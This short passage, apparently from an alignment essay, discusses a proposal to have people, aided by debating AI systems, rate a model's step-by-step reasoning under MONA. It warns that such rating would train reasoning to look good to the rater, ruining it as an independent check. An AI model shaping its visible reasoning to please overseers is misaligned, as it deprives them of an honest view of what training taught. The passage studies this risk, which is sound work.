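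A commenter on MONA proposed deliberately rating the model's reasoning. A person would choose between possible next steps, with help from AI systems that argue about each one, and would prefer several steps they can follow to one correct leap they can't. This is close to what Christiano wanted, and it might keep the reasoning understandable. But it would also reward reasoning for looking good to that person, so developers could no longer use it as an independent check on what the training had taught.
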